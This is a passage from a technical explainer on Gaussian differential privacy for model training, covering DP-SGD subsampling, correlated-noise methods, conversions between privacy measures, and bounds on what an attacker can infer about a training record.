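The theorem does not cover a step with a positive δ, because its κ₃ is infinite. Dong and colleagues handle such a step by splitting it into a part with δ = 0 and a separate chance δ of complete failure. Over many steps, the δ = 0 parts approach a Gaussian curve, while the chances of failure accumulate instead of averaging out. They accumulate to 1 − e^(−δ_total), where δ_total is the sum of the δs from each step.

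### Limits that are not Gaussian

In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues described what can happen when the condition on rare, large losses fails. In their example, each of n steps publishes a 0 or a 1. The chance of a 1 is λ₁/n without the record and λ₂/n with it. Each step becomes almost perfectly private as n grows, but a 1 still changes the evidence by log(λ₂/λ₁), however large n is.

The attacker only needs to count the ones, and for large n this count follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ₁ or λ₂. With means of 1 and 3, for example, an attacker who guesses "in" after seeing at least four ones has a false positive rate of 1.9% and a true positive rate of 35%. The limiting trade-off function is made of straight segments, so it is not G_μ for any positive μ.

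Pandey and colleagues then showed that whenever the combined curves of many nearly private steps converge, the limiting privacy loss has an infinitely divisible distribution, meaning that for every n, it is a sum of n independent, identically distributed parts. This class includes Gaussian losses, Poisson losses, and combinations of smooth Gaussian variation and sudden jumps. GDP describes the case with no jumps. If the number of steps is itself random, the limit can fall outside this class.

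They also settled whether s² always equals 2K, a pattern Dong and colleagues had noticed in all their examples in the original GDP paper. In a Gaussian limit, the privacy loss without the record is −K + sZ, where Z is a draw from N(0,1). The average of e^loss must be 1, because it equals the total probability of all outputs with the record present. For this normal distribution the average is e^(−K + s²/2), so s² must equal 2K. The limiting μ, 2K/s, is therefore s, the standard deviation of the total privacy loss.

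### Random batches weaken the attacker

The full-batch formula μ = √T/σ assumes that every step uses every record. DP-SGD normally draws a random batch for each step, and the step reveals nothing about records outside that batch. If the developer keeps the batches secret, the attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record.

Suppose each record enters the batch with probability p, and let f be the trade-off function for a step that certainly includes Alice's record. With probability p, the attacker faces that test. Otherwise the output is the same as it would be without her, and the attacker declares "in" at the false positive rate. The new trade-off function is therefore

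f_p = p·f + (1 − p)·Id, where Id(α) = 1 − α.

*Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) proves that this bound also holds when the rest of the batch is random. For example, with σ = 1, a full-batch step allows a true positive rate of 26.0% at a 5% false positive rate. If p is 1%, the true positive rate falls to 0.01 × 26.0% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.2%.

Sampling makes the curve asymmetric. An unusual output can strongly suggest that Alice's record was in the data, but no output of a single step can strongly suggest that it was absent, since she might just have missed the batch. The bound f_p applies when the dataset without her record is the first of the two, and its mirror image f_p⁻¹ applies when the order is reversed. A guarantee for both orders must use the lower of the two curves at each point. That lower curve may not be convex, so Dong and colleagues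 take the largest convex function that lies on or below it:

C_p(f) = min{f_p, f_p⁻¹}**.

The two stars stand for this last operation. When f is symmetric, C_p(f) follows f_p up to the point where f(x) = x, then a straight line of slope −1, and then f_p⁻¹. It equals f when p = 1 and Id, which represents perfect privacy, when p = 0.

Dong and colleagues applied C_p to each step and then combined the steps. This is valid but can be loose. According to van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, it can inflate μ by a factor of up to √2. Bu and colleagues instead combine the asymmetric curves first,

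f = (p·G_(1/σ) + (1 − p)·Id)^⊗T,

and apply min{f, f⁻¹}** once at the end. Their analysis uses the add/remove relation.

### A formula for DP-SGD

Bu and colleagues used the central limit theorem to replace this product with an explicit formula. A rough derivation takes four steps:

1. In the worst case, one training step gives the attacker a number x. Without the record, x comes from N(0,1). With it, x comes from N(1/σ,1) with probability p and from N(0,1) otherwise.
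2. The likelihood ratio is 1 + p(R − 1), where R = e^(x/σ − 1/(2σ²)). Without the record, R has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1.
3. When p is small, the logarithm of the ratio is close to p(R − 1), so the privacy loss of one step has a standard deviation of about p√(e^(1/σ²) − 1).
4. Over T steps the variances add, and μ is the standard deviation of the total:

μ ≈ p·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The approximation becomes exact as T goes to infinity if σ stays fixed and p√T approaches a constant, so p has to shrink as the run gets longer. The same formula covers the private version of Adam, another popular training algorithm, because Adam computes its extra quantities from gradients that already contain the noise.

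Gomez and colleagues analyse a run with settings from a published image classifier. It has a noise multiplier of 9.4, 50,000 training images, an expected batch size of 16,384 and 2,000 steps. The sampling probability is p = 16,384/50,000, or about 0.328, and e^(1/9.4²) − 1 is about 0.01138. Then

μ ≈ 0.328 × √(2,000 × 0.01138) ≈ 1.56.

The table compares this with two runs that use the same noise multiplier but give the attacker more information. In the middle row, the image is in 655 batches, the average for this run, and the attacker knows which ones.

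| How an image takes part | μ | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| In all 2,000 steps | 4.76 | 99% |
| In 655 steps known to the attacker | 2.72 | 65% |
| In random, secret batches | 1.56 | 22% |

The runs in the first and last rows do not train equally accurately, though, because a smaller batch spreads the same noise over fewer examples and so makes the average gradient noisier. A full-batch run would need a noise multiplier of 9.4/0.328, or about 28.7, to have the same noise in its average gradient as the sampled run. Its μ would then be √2,000/28.7, which is also 1.56. At this noise level, the main benefit of sampling is that it needs only a third of the gradient computations.

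When there is little noise, sampling loses more privacy than using full batches. At σ = 0.5, √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is 7.3 and 1/σ is 2, so a sampled run has a μ about 3.7 times as large as a full-batch run with equally noisy average gradients. Bu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, also show how quickly μ rises as the noise falls. With an expected batch size of 256, their formula gave μ = 0.57 for 60 passes through the data at σ = 1.1, and μ = 4.78 for 100 passes at σ = 0.5, with the extra passes accounting for a factor of only 1.3 in the increase.

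Replacing a record needs a different formula. For batches of fixed size under the replace-one relation, Dong and colleagues derived

μ ≈ √2 · p√T · √(e^(1/τ²)·Φ(3/(2τ)) + 3Φ(−1/(2τ)) − 2),

where τ is σ/2, because a replacement can move the sum of clipped gradients twice as far. With the worked run's settings this gives about 3.4, although some of the increase may come from the looseness of C_p.

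### Why the estimate can be too low

Bu and colleagues' formula describes the limit as runs grow longer, so the true privacy loss of an actual run can be larger than the formula gives. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, tested it with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷ and found that it "can significantly underreport the true epsilon value". *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) also warned that the version in Google's TensorFlow privacy software was an approximation rather than a strict upper bound.

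Rare, large losses cause the problem here too. At Gopi and colleagues' settings, the privacy loss of one step has a standard deviation of about 0.002. But if the record enters the batch and the noise pushes the output three standard deviations further in the record's direction, the loss is about 0.09, which is 45 times the loss's standard deviation. When the record is in the data, a loss at least that large occurs in about one step in 83,000, mostly in steps where the record is not in the batch and noise alone produces it. If the loss were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this would practically never happen. The value of ε at δ = 10⁻⁷ depends on such rare losses.

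Bu and colleagues had checked their approximation numerically and found it very accurate. They used the settings of the MNIST run with σ = 1.1, but cut the number of steps to 234 and raised p to keep p√T the same. The two findings are compatible because Bu and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves, where an error of one in a million is too small to see, and used more noise. In the worked run, with σ = 9.4, the estimate of 1.56 is also just below the tight value of 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues obtained with a numerical accountant.

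Numerical accountants have replaced the formula as the way to report guarantees. The accountant by Gopi and colleagues computes the distribution of the total privacy loss, with upper and lower bounds on the error. The formula is still useful for seeing how batch size, noise and training time affect privacy, and it extends to other kinds of sampling. Van Dijk and Ertan proved that the same limit holds when each example goes into exactly one randomly chosen batch per pass through the data. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) provides a numerical accountant for that scheme.

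### Correlated noise can give an exact μ

Some training methods need neither the limit theorem nor an accountant, because they don't use random sampling. This suits federated learning, in which people's phones compute updates on their own data and a server combines them. Phones join when they are available, so the server can't easily guarantee a random sample. Pillutla and colleagues trace much of this research to a 2021 paper by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, which introduced differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader (DP-FTRL).

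DP-FTRL and its successors add noise that is correlated between steps, so that part of the noise from one step cancels noise from earlier ones. The usual construction, called matrix factorisation, works like this:

1. Let G be a table with one row per step, containing that step's sum of clipped gradients. With a constant learning rate, the weights after each step depend on the running total of the rows. Write these totals as AG, where A is a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it.
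2. Split A into a product of two matrices, A = BC.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise Z to CG, then multiply by B. The result is B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ, which is the correct running totals plus correlated noise.

Multiplying by B is post-processing, so only CG + Z matters for privacy. As *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) explains, this amounts to a single use of the Gaussian mechanism, however many steps the run has. If the clipping limit is 1 and Z has standard deviation σ, then

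μ = sens(C)/σ,

where sens(C) is the furthest that one record can move CG. This value is exact and known before training starts. The result also holds when later gradients depend on earlier noisy weights, as they do in training.

Ordinary DP-SGD without sampling is the case where C is the identity matrix and B = A. If a record is used in k steps, sens(C) is √k and μ is √k/σ, as the sum-of-squares rule gives. For other choices of C, sens(C) also depends on how far apart those steps are, so the developer has to decide in advance how often and at what intervals a record may be reused.

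Suppose training has 1,000 steps and each record takes part in one. With independent noise, μ is 1/σ, and the noise in the final running total has a standard deviation of √1,000·σ, or about 32σ. Now let B and C both be the square root of A, the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself. Each update then contains fresh noise, minus half of the fresh noise from the previous step, minus an eighth of that from the step before, and so on. The sensitivity of C is about 1.8, so the fresh noise must be 1.8 times as large to keep μ at 1/σ. But much of this noise cancels in the running total, so the final standard deviation is about 3.3σ.

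Cutting the noise in the running total to a tenth does not necessarily cut the damage to accuracy to a tenth, because the usual measures of total noise don't perfectly predict how well the model will perform (*DP-λCGD*, 2026). Still, Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, derived exact error bounds for linear regression and proved that correlated noise can do better than independent noise, by an amount that depends on the shape of the problem.

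Cancelling old noise can also take a lot of memory, since each step's noise has as many numbers as the model has weights. *DP-λCGD* needs less memory because it correlates noise only between neighbouring steps. In its experiments, the method outperformed DP-SGD with essentially the same memory, and was competitive with methods that cancel noise from much earlier steps.

The exact formula does not account for the privacy gained by keeping batches secret. If the developer also samples batches at random, the attacker again sees a mixture of Gaussians, and μ = sens(C)/σ is only an upper bound on the privacy loss.

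## How does it compare with epsilon–delta and other privacy measures?

Most papers on private training report an ε at a fixed δ, and some use measures based on the Rényi divergence. A μ-GDP guarantee can be converted into any of these measures. Converting from them to GDP usually loses information, and a single (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ does not imply μ-GDP for any μ.

### From μ to epsilon and delta

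For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest possible value of

Pr[S with the record] − e^ε · Pr[S without the record]

over all sets S of outputs. Under μ-GDP, the worst case is telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1), so δ follows in three steps:

1. The difference is largest when S contains every output whose likelihood ratio is above e^ε, and no others.
2. The ratio e^(μx − μ²/2) is above e^ε when x is above ε/μ + μ/2.
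3. A draw from N(μ,1) lands there with probability Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2), and a draw from N(0,1) with probability Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

This gives

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At μ = 1, for example, δ is 0.38 when ε = 0, 0.13 when ε = 1, 0.0015 when ε = 3 and 0.00005 when ε = 4. The function δ(ε) is the mechanism's privacy profile. Dong and colleagues proved that a mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if and only if it satisfies (ε, δ(ε))-differential privacy for every ε ≥ 0, so this conversion loses no information.

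The same equivalence holds for any symmetric trade-off function f. An (ε, δ) pair requires the false negative rate to be at least 1 − δ − e^ε·α. On a graph of the trade-off function, this is a straight line with slope −e^ε that starts at height 1 − δ. To find δ for a given ε, draw a line with that slope and raise it until it touches the curve. The line then starts at height 1 − δ(ε). In symbols,

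δ(ε) = 1 + f*(−e^ε), where f*(y) is the largest value of yx − f(x) for x between 0 and 1.

The function f* is known as the convex conjugate of f. A convex curve is also the upper edge of all the lines that touch it from below, so the profile determines the curve:

f(α) = sup over ε ≥ 0 of max{0, 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ(ε) − α)}.

The toy mechanism with three outputs has a trade-off curve with a corner at (0.2, 0.5). For small ε, the line touches the curve at that corner, which gives δ(ε) = 0.5 − 0.2e^ε. δ falls from 0.3 at ε = 0 to zero at ε = 0.916, where e^ε is 2.5, the largest likelihood ratio in the mechanism's table. The mechanism therefore satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0) at ε = 0.916.

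### How much a single pair leaves out

The ε values in the table come from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026). The last two columns compare what μ-GDP guarantees with what someone could conclude from the pair (ε, 10⁻⁵) alone.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives, from μ | The same limit, from ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
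|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.4% | about 7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.2% | about 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 37.2% | over 99.9% |

At μ = 1 and a 1% false positive rate, the limit on the attack's success rate from the single pair is nearly nine times the true maximum. The pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) gives a line that touches the Gaussian curve at an extremely low false positive rate, and at 1% the line is far below the curve. A pair with a larger δ would give a tighter limit there, but papers rarely report one.

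The table also shows that ε depends heavily on the choice of δ. Developers usually choose δ based on the size of the dataset, so values of ε from papers that use different datasets often aren't comparable. *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives an example in which the mechanism with the larger ε is safer. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, while one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26.

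### Rényi and concentrated differential privacy

Before numerical accountants, researchers mostly tracked the privacy of training runs with the Rényi divergence. For an order λ above 1, it is

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ].

This averages a power of the likelihood ratio. A higher order λ gives more weight to rare outputs that are strong evidence about the record. A mechanism satisfies (λ, r)-Rényi differential privacy if D_λ is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whichever of the two comes first. Most mechanisms have a different r at each order, and the function r(λ) is the mechanism's Rényi profile.

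Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) reduces this profile to one number. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_λ ≤ ρλ for every λ above 1. This straight-line limit comes from the Gaussian mechanism, because for two Gaussians that are μ apart

D_λ(N(μ,1)‖N(0,1)) = 1/(λ − 1) · log e^(λ(λ − 1)μ²/2) = λμ²/2.

Under μ-GDP, a single procedure can turn these two Gaussians into the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets, and processing never increases a Rényi divergence. Therefore

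μ-GDP implies (μ²/2)-zCDP.

Pillutla and colleagues note that one full-batch step of DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = 1/(2σ²) under add/remove adjacency. The ρ values add up over a sequence of steps, which is the same rule as adding the squares of the μ values.

Researchers still use Rényi-based measures because they are easier to calculate for some algorithms. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of tracking each person's privacy loss separately and choosing a model's training settings privately.

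A Rényi guarantee also implies (ε, δ) guarantees. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) gives a widely used conversion, which *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) writes as follows. A mechanism with (λ, r)-Rényi differential privacy satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any ε ≥ 0 with

δ = e^((λ − 1)(r − ε))/λ · (1 − 1/λ)^(λ − 1).

For zCDP, r is ρλ, and the developer can pick the order λ that gives the smallest ε. A mechanism with μ = 1 has ρ = 0.5. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order is about 5.4, which gives ε = 4.73. The exact profile gives 4.38, so converting through zCDP raises the reported ε by about 8%.

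### What is lost in going back to μ

A Gaussian mechanism with ρ = 0.5 satisfies 1-GDP, but some other mechanisms with the same ρ do not. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that the smallest μ that works for every ρ-zCDP mechanism is

μ(ρ) = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + e^(−t))), where t is the solution of ρ = t·tanh(t/2).

The worst case is randomised response, a mechanism that gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with some probability above one half and the false answer otherwise. When ρ = 0.5, t is about 1.04, and the answer is true 74% of the time. An attacker who believes the answer makes each kind of error 26% of the time. With the Gaussian mechanism at ρ = 0.5, an attacker cannot get both error rates below 31%. A guarantee that covers both mechanisms needs μ = 1.28.

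Chen and colleagues also proved simpler limits,

√(πρ) ≤ μ(ρ) ≤ √(8ρ),

and showed that neither constant can be improved. Converting μ to ρ and back therefore multiplies it by about 1.25 when μ is small and by almost 2 when it is very large. For instance, μ = 0.5 becomes 0.63 and μ = 2 becomes 2.77.

With several releases, it is better to convert each one to GDP before combining them. For two releases with ρ = 2 each, the total is μ = 3.91 this way, compared with 4.30 if the developer adds the ρ values first.

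Part of the loss comes from using a Gaussian curve for a limit that isn't Gaussian. Riess and colleagues found the best trade-off curve of any shape that follows from a full Rényi profile. Their argument treats the attacker's test as a procedure that turns the mechanism's output into a yes or a no:

1. Suppose a test has false positive rate α and false negative rate β. The probability of "yes" is α without the record and 1 − β with it.
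2. The Rényi divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions can't be larger than the divergence between the mechanism's outputs. At every order, the profile therefore rules out some pairs of error rates.
3. If no order rules out a pair, some mechanism with only two outputs fits the profile and lets an attacker reach exactly those error rates.

The best curve obtainable from a mechanism's Rényi profile is the highest of the limits from the separate orders at each false positive rate. Orders from ½ to 1 are needed too, although the original definition uses only those above 1. A tighter curve requires more information about the mechanism than its Rényi profile.

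At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker facing a mechanism with μ = 1 has a true positive rate of at most 9.2%. Someone who knows only that the mechanism has ρ = 0.5 can guarantee only that the rate is at most 12.5%. Converting ρ back to μ gives μ = 1.28, which raises the limit to 14.9%.

### From epsilon to μ

Pure differential privacy does imply a finite μ. Gomez and colleagues proved that every mechanism that satisfies the older definition with δ = 0 also satisfies GDP with

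μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)).

Randomised response is the worst case here too. Its trade-off function consists of two straight segments that meet where both error rates are 1/(e^ε + 1). The formula gives the Gaussian curve through that corner, which has μ = 1.23 when ε = 1. Converting through zCDP gives a slightly weaker bound. The standard conversion gives ρ = ε²/2 = 0.5, and the sharp conversion from ρ then gives μ = 1.28.

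The formula gives a μ that is valid for every mechanism with the same ε, so it can overstate the μ of a particular one. The toy mechanism's ε of 0.916 converts to μ = 1.13, but its smallest valid μ is 0.84.

Kulynych and Honkela suggest a different rule, μ = ε/5, for people used to choosing a pure ε who want a μ of comparable strength. They derived it by matching attack success under the two definitions, mostly at low false positive rates. The rule converts ε = 1 to μ = 0.2, but a mechanism with ε = 1 doesn't necessarily satisfy 0.2-GDP.

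A single (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ cannot be converted to a GDP guarantee, because it allows a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, which GDP rules out however large μ is. Looking up μ from a published ε and δ is therefore valid only if the mechanism is known to be Gaussian.

### Finding the smallest μ for a training run

Gomez and colleagues, who want μ to be the main privacy figure that developers report, calculate its smallest valid value with a numerical accountant, which works from the training algorithm itself:

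1. Find a pair of distributions, P and Q, that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of one training step on any two neighbouring datasets. For DP-SGD with random batches under add/remove, P is N(0,1), and Q is N(1/σ,1) with probability p and N(0,1) otherwise.
2. Compute how the privacy loss of one step, log(Q/P), is distributed under P and under Q. Round the possible losses to a finite grid of values.
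3. Find the distribution of the total loss over all steps. A fast Fourier transform does this quickly.
4. For each value w on the grid, suppose that the attacker declares "in" when the total loss is above w. The resulting error rates, α and β, are one corner of the run's trade-off curve.
5. Compute Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β) at each corner. The largest result is the smallest valid μ.

The last step needs to check only the corners because the run's curve is straight between them. The Gaussian curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points, so if it is not above the run's curve at two neighbouring corners, it is not above it anywhere between them. For the toy mechanism, both inner corners give 0.84. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

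### How closely one number fits

To measure how much the smallest valid μ overstates the risk, Gomez and colleagues use a quantity they call regret, which they adapted from a 2024 paper by Kaissis and colleagues. If f is the true curve and g is the curve implied by the reported figure, regret is the smallest κ such that

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) for every α.

It measures how far the true curve has to move left and down until no part of it is above the reported curve.

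Regret can also be stated in terms of wrong guesses. Suppose an attacker starts with some belief about how likely the record is to be in the data, and wants to be wrong as rarely as possible. The minimum error rate calculated from the reported curve may be lower than the attacker's true minimum. Regret is the largest gap between the two over all starting beliefs. For the toy mechanism, the gap is largest for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 71% chance that the record is absent. This attacker must be wrong at least 28.6% of the time, but 0.84-GDP guarantees only 26.1%, so the regret is 0.025.

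If the regret is below 0.01, the reported figure overstates the attacker's advantage (the largest gap between true and false positive rates) by at most two percentage points. Below that threshold, Gomez and colleagues treat μ as an essentially complete description of privacy.

Their main example is the image classifier from the previous section, which De and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and reported as (8, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private. The accountant gives μ = 1.57 with a regret of about 0.001. At a false positive rate of 10%, 1.57-GDP limits the true positive rate to 61%, while the single (ε, δ) pair allows about 99.95%.

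The next table shows the regret of different measures for this run and for a single release with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

| Reported measure | Laplace noise | CIFAR-10 run |
|---|---|---|
| ε with δ = 0 | 3.43% | no finite ε |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 3.42% | 21.7% |
| ρ-zCDP | 4.83% | 21.8% |
| Full Rényi profile | 3.38% | 20.8% |
| μ-GDP | 3.70% | 0.10% |

GDP describes the training run more accurately than pure differential privacy describes Laplace noise, a standard way to achieve pure differential privacy.

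However, the table exaggerates the weakness of the two Rényi-based measures. Gomez and colleagues used the quick conversion from *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* because the exact one was slow and numerically unstable. A run with μ = 1.57 has a ρ of at most 1.23, which Chen and colleagues' theorem converts to μ = 2.09. The gap between the Gaussian curves for these two values of μ corresponds to a regret of about 7%. Most of the 21.8% therefore comes from the quick conversion, though even 7% is far more than GDP's 0.1%.

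A summary table in the paper lists the same classifier at μ = 1.3 instead of 1.57, the value that fits the actual training settings. The approximate formula for DP-SGD gives 1.30 if the sampling probability is based on all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, and 1.56 if it is based on the 50,000 used for training. The table's other three values for models trained only on CIFAR-10 also match the formula with 60,000 images.

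GDP also fits TopDown, the algorithm the US Census Bureau used to protect the 2020 census results. Gomez and colleagues found that TopDown satisfies 2.702-GDP and that the Gaussian curve closely follows its trade-off curve. Their calculation took a few seconds on a laptop, while earlier code for the same analysis took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors. The guarantee is not strong despite the close fit, because at μ = 2.702 the strongest possible attacker could bring both error rates down to about 9%.

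For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that regret stays below 0.01 when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training has at least 400 steps. They based this on tests of 400, 1,000 and 2,000 steps at various noise levels and sampling rates. More noise and more steps always improved the fit, but the effect of the sampling rate was irregular. The rule doesn't cover runs with less noise, such as the MNIST runs with σ = 1.1 and σ = 0.5, so their developers would need to calculate the regret.

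### Is μ only an approximation?

The definition of μ-GDP involves no limit, and a privacy accountant can compute μ for a run of any length. Some researchers object that GDP is an asymptotic guarantee, accurate only as the number of steps goes to infinity, but this is true only of the formulas based on the central limit theorem.

Because batches are random, the CIFAR-10 run does not satisfy 1.57-GDP at every false positive rate, although the figure is sound at any rate that matters in practice. A record has a tiny chance of entering every batch, in which case it affects the output as much as it would without sampling. At extremely small false positive rates, this possibility determines how well the attacker can do, and the μ needed to cover it approaches √T/σ, which is 4.76 for this run. Accountants don't capture this because they work with a finite range of losses.

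Gomez and colleagues argue that regret differs from δ, in response to the objection that μ with its regret is just another two-parameter measure like ε with its δ. Changing δ changes the meaning of ε, so comparing two values of ε requires knowing the δ for each. Regret measures only how much μ overstates the risk, and μ remains a valid upper limit on the risk even when regret is large. A mechanism with a smaller μ has a stronger guarantee at every false positive rate.

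This reply is convincing, but Gomez and colleagues go too far when they describe μ values as directly comparable across any papers or settings. Two μ values are comparable only if they also use the same neighbour relation and the same unit of privacy. For example, the CIFAR-10 run has a μ of 1.57 under the add/remove relation but about 3.4 by the approximate formula for replace-one.

### Mechanisms that GDP describes badly

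GDP fits randomised response poorly because the mechanism's trade-off function has a sharp corner. At ε = 1, the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.23 matches it at the corner and the two ends but is too low everywhere else. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect at most 0.27% of records under randomised response, but 1.23-GDP would allow 3.2%. The regret is 0.058, well above the 0.01 threshold. For a single use of this mechanism, ε is better to report because it describes the curve exactly.

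Report-noisy-max, which adds noise to the score of each option and publishes only the option with the highest noisy score, is harder to assess. A training method called PATE uses it to combine the votes of many models trained on separate parts of the private data. Gomez and colleagues say that nobody knows whether its trade-off function, privacy profile or μ has a simple formula in general.

Chen and colleagues have since derived a valid μ for one important case, the exponential mechanism, which picks an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. For any two neighbouring datasets, this mechanism's privacy loss always lies in an interval of fixed width, a property called bounded range. Their μ is the smallest that covers every mechanism with a given width. Developers can report it, but the regret may still be high.

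For propose-test-release, the obstacle is that researchers have analysed it only in terms of ε and δ, and nobody has yet worked out its full trade-off function. The method first runs a private test of whether a low-noise answer would be safe for the dataset, and answers only if the test passes. The test occasionally passes when it shouldn't, and the δ in the guarantee covers those failures. The obstacle is the same for smooth sensitivity, which adjusts the amount of noise to the dataset.

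When the regret is high or no finite μ exists, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available alongside the usual ε and δ. That guarantee could be a table of the privacy profile, the trade-off curve or a value of ρ.

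## What can an attacker with the weights learn about one record?

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run as many tests on them as they like. If the training run satisfies μ-GDP, μ limits how much all of these tests together can reveal about any one training record, even if the attacker knows every other record and saw every intermediate state of the model.

### Was the record in the data?

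Rearranging the formula for G_μ gives the highest true positive rate directly:

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

The attacker's advantage, the largest gap between the two rates, also has a simple formula. The gap is largest when the attacker puts the threshold halfway between the two bell curves, where both are equally high. The true positive rate is then Φ(μ/2) and the false positive rate is Φ(−μ/2), so

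advantage ≤ 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

| μ | Highest TPR at 0.01% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.23% | 1.9% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.48% | 3.4% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 37.2% | 0.68 |

The advantage is a poor guide to the most worrying attacks. At μ = 1, an attacker reaches the advantage of 0.38 by wrongly flagging 31% of the people who were not in the data. An attacker who flags very few people but is usually right about them can do more harm. The columns for low false positive rates describe that attacker better.

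### How far can a belief move?

By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the attacker's prior odds that the record was in the data by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. At μ = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, this ratio is at most 18.3.

An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person was in the data has odds of 1 to 1. A positive result raises the odds to 18.3 to 1, or about 95%. If the attacker starts at 1%, a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 18 to 99, or 16%. But this test identifies only about 1.8% of the people who were in the data. The other members get a negative result, which lowers a 50% belief only to 49.6%.

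Kulynych and Honkela calculate how often an attacker's accusations can be correct when half of the candidates were in the data. If the attacker identifies only 1% of members, up to 81% of the accusations can be correct at μ = 0.5, 96% at μ = 1 and 99.9% at μ = 2.

Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) limits how far any output can move an attacker's belief about a record. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate never exceeds e^ε, so at ε = 1 no output can raise a belief of 50% above 73%. GDP sets no such limit. At μ = 1, the ratio can reach 55 at a false positive rate of 0.001%, so GDP can make near-certainty very rare but can't rule it out.

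With Gaussian noise, when a record is in the data, the probability that an output has a likelihood ratio above e^ε is exactly Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), which is a term in the formula for the privacy profile. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the record was used needs a ratio above 19 to become more than 95% sure. If the record was used, the chance of such an output is less than one in 100 million at μ = 0.5, about 0.7% at μ = 1 and about 32% at μ = 2.

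These figures assume that the attacker knows exactly which two datasets to compare. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows all but one of the people in a dataset of fixed size. If the unknown person isn't Alice, the attacker has to average over everyone else it could be, which usually weakens the evidence. In simulations with Gaussian noise, the attacker's beliefs moved outside the range for a given ε several orders of magnitude less often than the theoretical limit allowed.

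### What did the record contain?

Membership is often no secret. Everyone may know that a hospital trained its model on all of its patients, or that a social network trained on all of its users. The attacker then wants to know what a record contains, and researchers usually distinguish three kinds of attack:

- **Singling out** means finding a description that fits the target's record and nobody else's, such as "Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin".
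- **Attribute inference** means guessing one fact in the record, such as a diagnosis.
- **Reconstruction** means producing the whole record, or something close enough to it by a chosen measure.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that one formula limits all three. Let the baseline be the best chance of success that the attacker would have without seeing the output. If training is f-DP, then

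success ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

which under μ-GDP becomes

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ).

This is the membership formula with the baseline in place of the false positive rate. The proof compares the real training run with one that never used the target's record:

1. Suppose the secret has the value z. The attack succeeds on some set of outputs. Let b(z) be the probability that training without the record gives an output in that set. By f-DP, training with the record gives one with probability at most 1 − f(b(z)).
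2. Average over all the values that z might have. Since f is convex, the average of 1 − f(b(z)) is at most 1 − f(b), where b is the average of b(z).
3. When training never used the record, the output contains no information about z. The attacker is then only guessing, so b is at most the baseline. Since f never increases, the success rate is at most 1 − f(baseline).

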